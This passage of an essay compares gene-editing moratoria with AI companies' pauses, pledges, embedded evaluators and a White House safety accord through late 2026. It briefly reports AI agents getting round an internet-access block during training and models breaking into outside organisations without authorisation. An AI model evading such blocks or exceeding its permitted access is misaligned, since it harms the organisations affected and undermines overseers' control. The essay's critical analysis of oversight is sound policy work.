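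Thousands of scientists had kept to the understanding, but one who disagreed was enough to break it, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. The pause on recombinant DNA had the same problem in principle, though far fewer people could have broken it in 1974.

### The argument over a moratorium

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in Nature for a moratorium on births from edited embryos. They included Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. Governments would promise to allow no such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, spent about two years discussing the plan internationally and found broad agreement among its own people. Laboratory research on embryos could continue.

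Some prominent scientists refused to support the moratorium. Jennifer Doudna, who later shared a Nobel Prize with Charpentier for CRISPR, preferred strict regulation that left a path to responsible use. David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, feared that the word "moratorium" would make the rules too rigid to change as the science improved. The disagreement was partly about wording, because the proposal had an end date and a procedure for exceptions. A more serious objection was that He Jiankui had already ignored one appeal, and a second appeal without penalties might not stop the next person like him. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have started a pregnancy.

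In May 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium. The same year, two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced that they would work on editing embryos to prevent serious inherited diseases, starting with laboratory research. Preventive raised about $30 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that its backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and that it had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive denied that it was rushing towards the birth of a gene-edited baby. Congress bars American regulators from considering applications for trials of embryo editing, through a condition that it first attached to their budget in 2015 and has to renew every year.

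A ten-year halt would last until 2035, a long time for a start-up to rely on its investors' money. A company can also open a clinic in a country with looser rules, which would have been difficult for a university scientist with a public grant in 1974. Researchers on mirror life had an easier task in 2024, because nobody could yet make or sell the organism they gave up.

### Promises and pauses at the AI companies

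In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards. This was the clearest limit that any leading AI company had set itself in advance. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the new policy separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, about which Anthropic writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

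Anthropic withdrew its promise before ever having to stop because of it, though there is some honesty in withdrawing a promise that a company no longer expects to keep. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, is quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* as arguing that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

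Actual pauses came after accidents. On 18 August, four weeks after disclosing its part in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September OpenAI stopped a training run after the agent being trained got round a block on its internet access. It also said that, until it was confident of better safeguards, it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools. At the end of the month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Outsiders can see whether a model goes on sale, but they have mostly had to rely on OpenAI's account of the training pauses.

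Anthropic also had accidents. It reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations. It then paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work, which is a better rule than a fixed return date. Axios also noted that neither company was stopping altogether. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", with companies using the extra time to build stronger controls.

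That summer, many employees of the AI companies, and some of their leaders, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for more coordination on the speed of development. The signatures required nothing of the companies, but they showed executives that many of the employees they most needed to keep would support a slowdown.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

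### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic acted on its pledge within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit that had also investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say whether it thinks a removal was justified. A less trusted group of evaluators still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

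OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether its models could covertly work against the company's intentions. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, but they may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), welcomes the agreements but considers them well short of what Altman promised. He seems right, since each group has a set subject and limited access, whereas METR's team at Anthropic works much as employees do.

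The White House accord on AI safety had made less progress. President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The government was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. When the signatories met officials again on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, they were still setting dates for their main duties. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they accepted.

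| Promise | Position in early December 2026 | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: evaluators with employee-like access | METR's team started in October | METR can report on it directly |
| OpenAI: the same kind of access | Four agreements on narrower terms | The evaluators have described their terms |
| Anthropic: delay its next large training run | Due to last until January | Not the original starting date |
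| Accord: internal safety team and outside auditor | Due by 31 December 2026 | Only the deadline |
| Accord: minimum internal standards | Due by 31 January 2027 | Only the deadline |
| Accord: review by an independent board committee | Companies "will aim" for 31 January 2027 | Only the deadline |

The delay in the third row dates from 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. He said the company had already moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions). He said no incident had prompted this. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers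 had moved from capability to safety and security work, that more than 100 other employees would follow, and that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. It also notes that on 26 October the company had already disclosed, in the papers for its share sale, a delay of more than a month. That makes it more believable that something was delayed, because a false statement to investors can have serious legal consequences. METR's team is well placed to check the rest, and a published confirmation would answer most of this criticism.

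Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days after training it. If the company trained such a model every three months, the rule would keep its newest model out of that research about 15 per cent of the time (14 ÷ 91). The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would be much stricter, raising this to between 66 and 99 per cent. Anthropic's voluntary rule also exempts safety work, and the company decides which projects count as safety.

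### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

Anthropic's policy also contains an advance warning threshold, which the company reached in November. The threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress because of AI's help with research.

In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's figures. Nobody can measure progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold at that point. METR later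 estimated the speed-up at about 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and models, and do more research on security and alignment. These are useful precautions, but the policy did not require the company to stop. Anthropic had disclosed the training delay two weeks earlier, so the delay was not, at least formally, a response to this finding.

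The company deserves some credit for making the determination when it could have argued that the figures were still uncertain. But crossing the threshold leads mainly to closer monitoring, which is very different from what the company promised in 2023.

### Investors, competition law and secrecy

A company that depends on investors may find it hard to hold back. Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Amodei said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Critics, however, suspect that talk of danger helps to sell shares. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for an industry-wide slowdown in June, days after it reportedly filed for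 a share sale at a valuation of almost $1 trillion.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the November delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches adds that index funds had to buy the shares that same day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. Investors might react quite differently if a delay let a rival take the company's largest customers.

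Competition law is a less obvious obstacle to joint limits. Since 1890 American law has forbidden rivals to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among AI companies to delay new models could look like one. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American car makers of conspiring to slow the development of pollution controls, and they settled the case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Companies can still share safety research, and each can slow down by itself. The legal risk of a joint promise may be one reason AI executives announce separate pledges and invite others to match them. A joint limit would be much safer legally if Congress authorised it.

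AI companies keep their methods secret, whereas Asilomar's scientists published theirs, so their colleagues could judge the danger for themselves. When METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a guide to going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason to withhold a training method, but withholding evidence means that the public has to trust METR, and METR has to trust that Anthropic showed it everything relevant.

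The evaluators have interests too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, that its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. An accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, yet one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, agreed in 2025 to help sell Anthropic's products to its own clients. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a good case that testing only finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. Apollo also offers its own monitoring software and now works inside OpenAI, so it gains if companies accept this argument. These interests don't show that any particular finding is wrong,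 but an evaluator paid from a public fund, with access that the company could not withdraw, would be easier to believe.

Amodei thinks that competition can sometimes encourage restraint. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Altman's quick promise to match the evaluator pledge fits this account. But OpenAI's agreements are narrower, which shows how a practice can weaken when a rival copies it. Mowshowitz raises the objection, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race for capability. Amodei now argues that only a law can make every company comply.

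### Stopping after an accident and stopping at a limit

After an accident, even a company that doesn't want to slow down has selfish reasons to pause for repairs. Its managers also decide when to restart, and in August OpenAI restarted within weeks.

A limit accepted in advance commits a company before it knows how much it would lose by stopping. The limit should specify what triggers the stop, what must stop, who judges whether the trigger has occurred and what would allow work to resume. The 1974 letter did most of this by naming the experiments and calling for a conference to decide how they could resume. Anthropic's 2023 pledge had a trigger and an action, but the company judged its own compliance and could rewrite the pledge. The 14-day rule has a clear trigger and length, though Amodei calls it an experiment.

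Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026 because of its hacking abilities, and Amodei later wrote that this probably used up much of a lead of several months. The decision is better evidence of restraint than a pause for repairs, because no accident forced it and it seems to have set the company back. But the company had made no earlier promise that obliged it to wait.

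On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. They give up very little today by proposing a flexible limit on systems that nobody has built. Such a limit would be an advance commitment if OpenAI adopted it and specified a number.

### A record that would count

Scientists who knew about the pregnancy from embryos He Jiankui had edited did not report it before the birth. Self-restraint in genetics would look more reliable if scientists reported a forbidden pregnancy before the birth, and if Preventive and similar companies published their plans and kept to a ten-year halt even when a clinic abroad offered to do the work. The absence of known births would be weaker evidence, because a private clinic and its patients could both have reasons to keep quiet.

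For AI, the accord's deadlines at the end of December and January are an easy first test, because they require companies to hire people and hold meetings but not to give up anything they want to build. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work in January. An extension confirmed by METR, especially after a rival had released a better model, would be considerably stronger evidence that developers keep to their own limits.

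The best evidence that developers keep to their own limits would come from several companies over several years. Each would publish a limit, let independent evaluators decide when it had reached that limit, and then stop the specified work even though this lost it customers. Each would also have to keep to its limit after a change of chief executive and a fall in its share price. Companies that had made no commitment would need to show similar restraint, since one large developer that carried on could make the others' restraint useless. No AI company was known to have met this standard by early December 2026.
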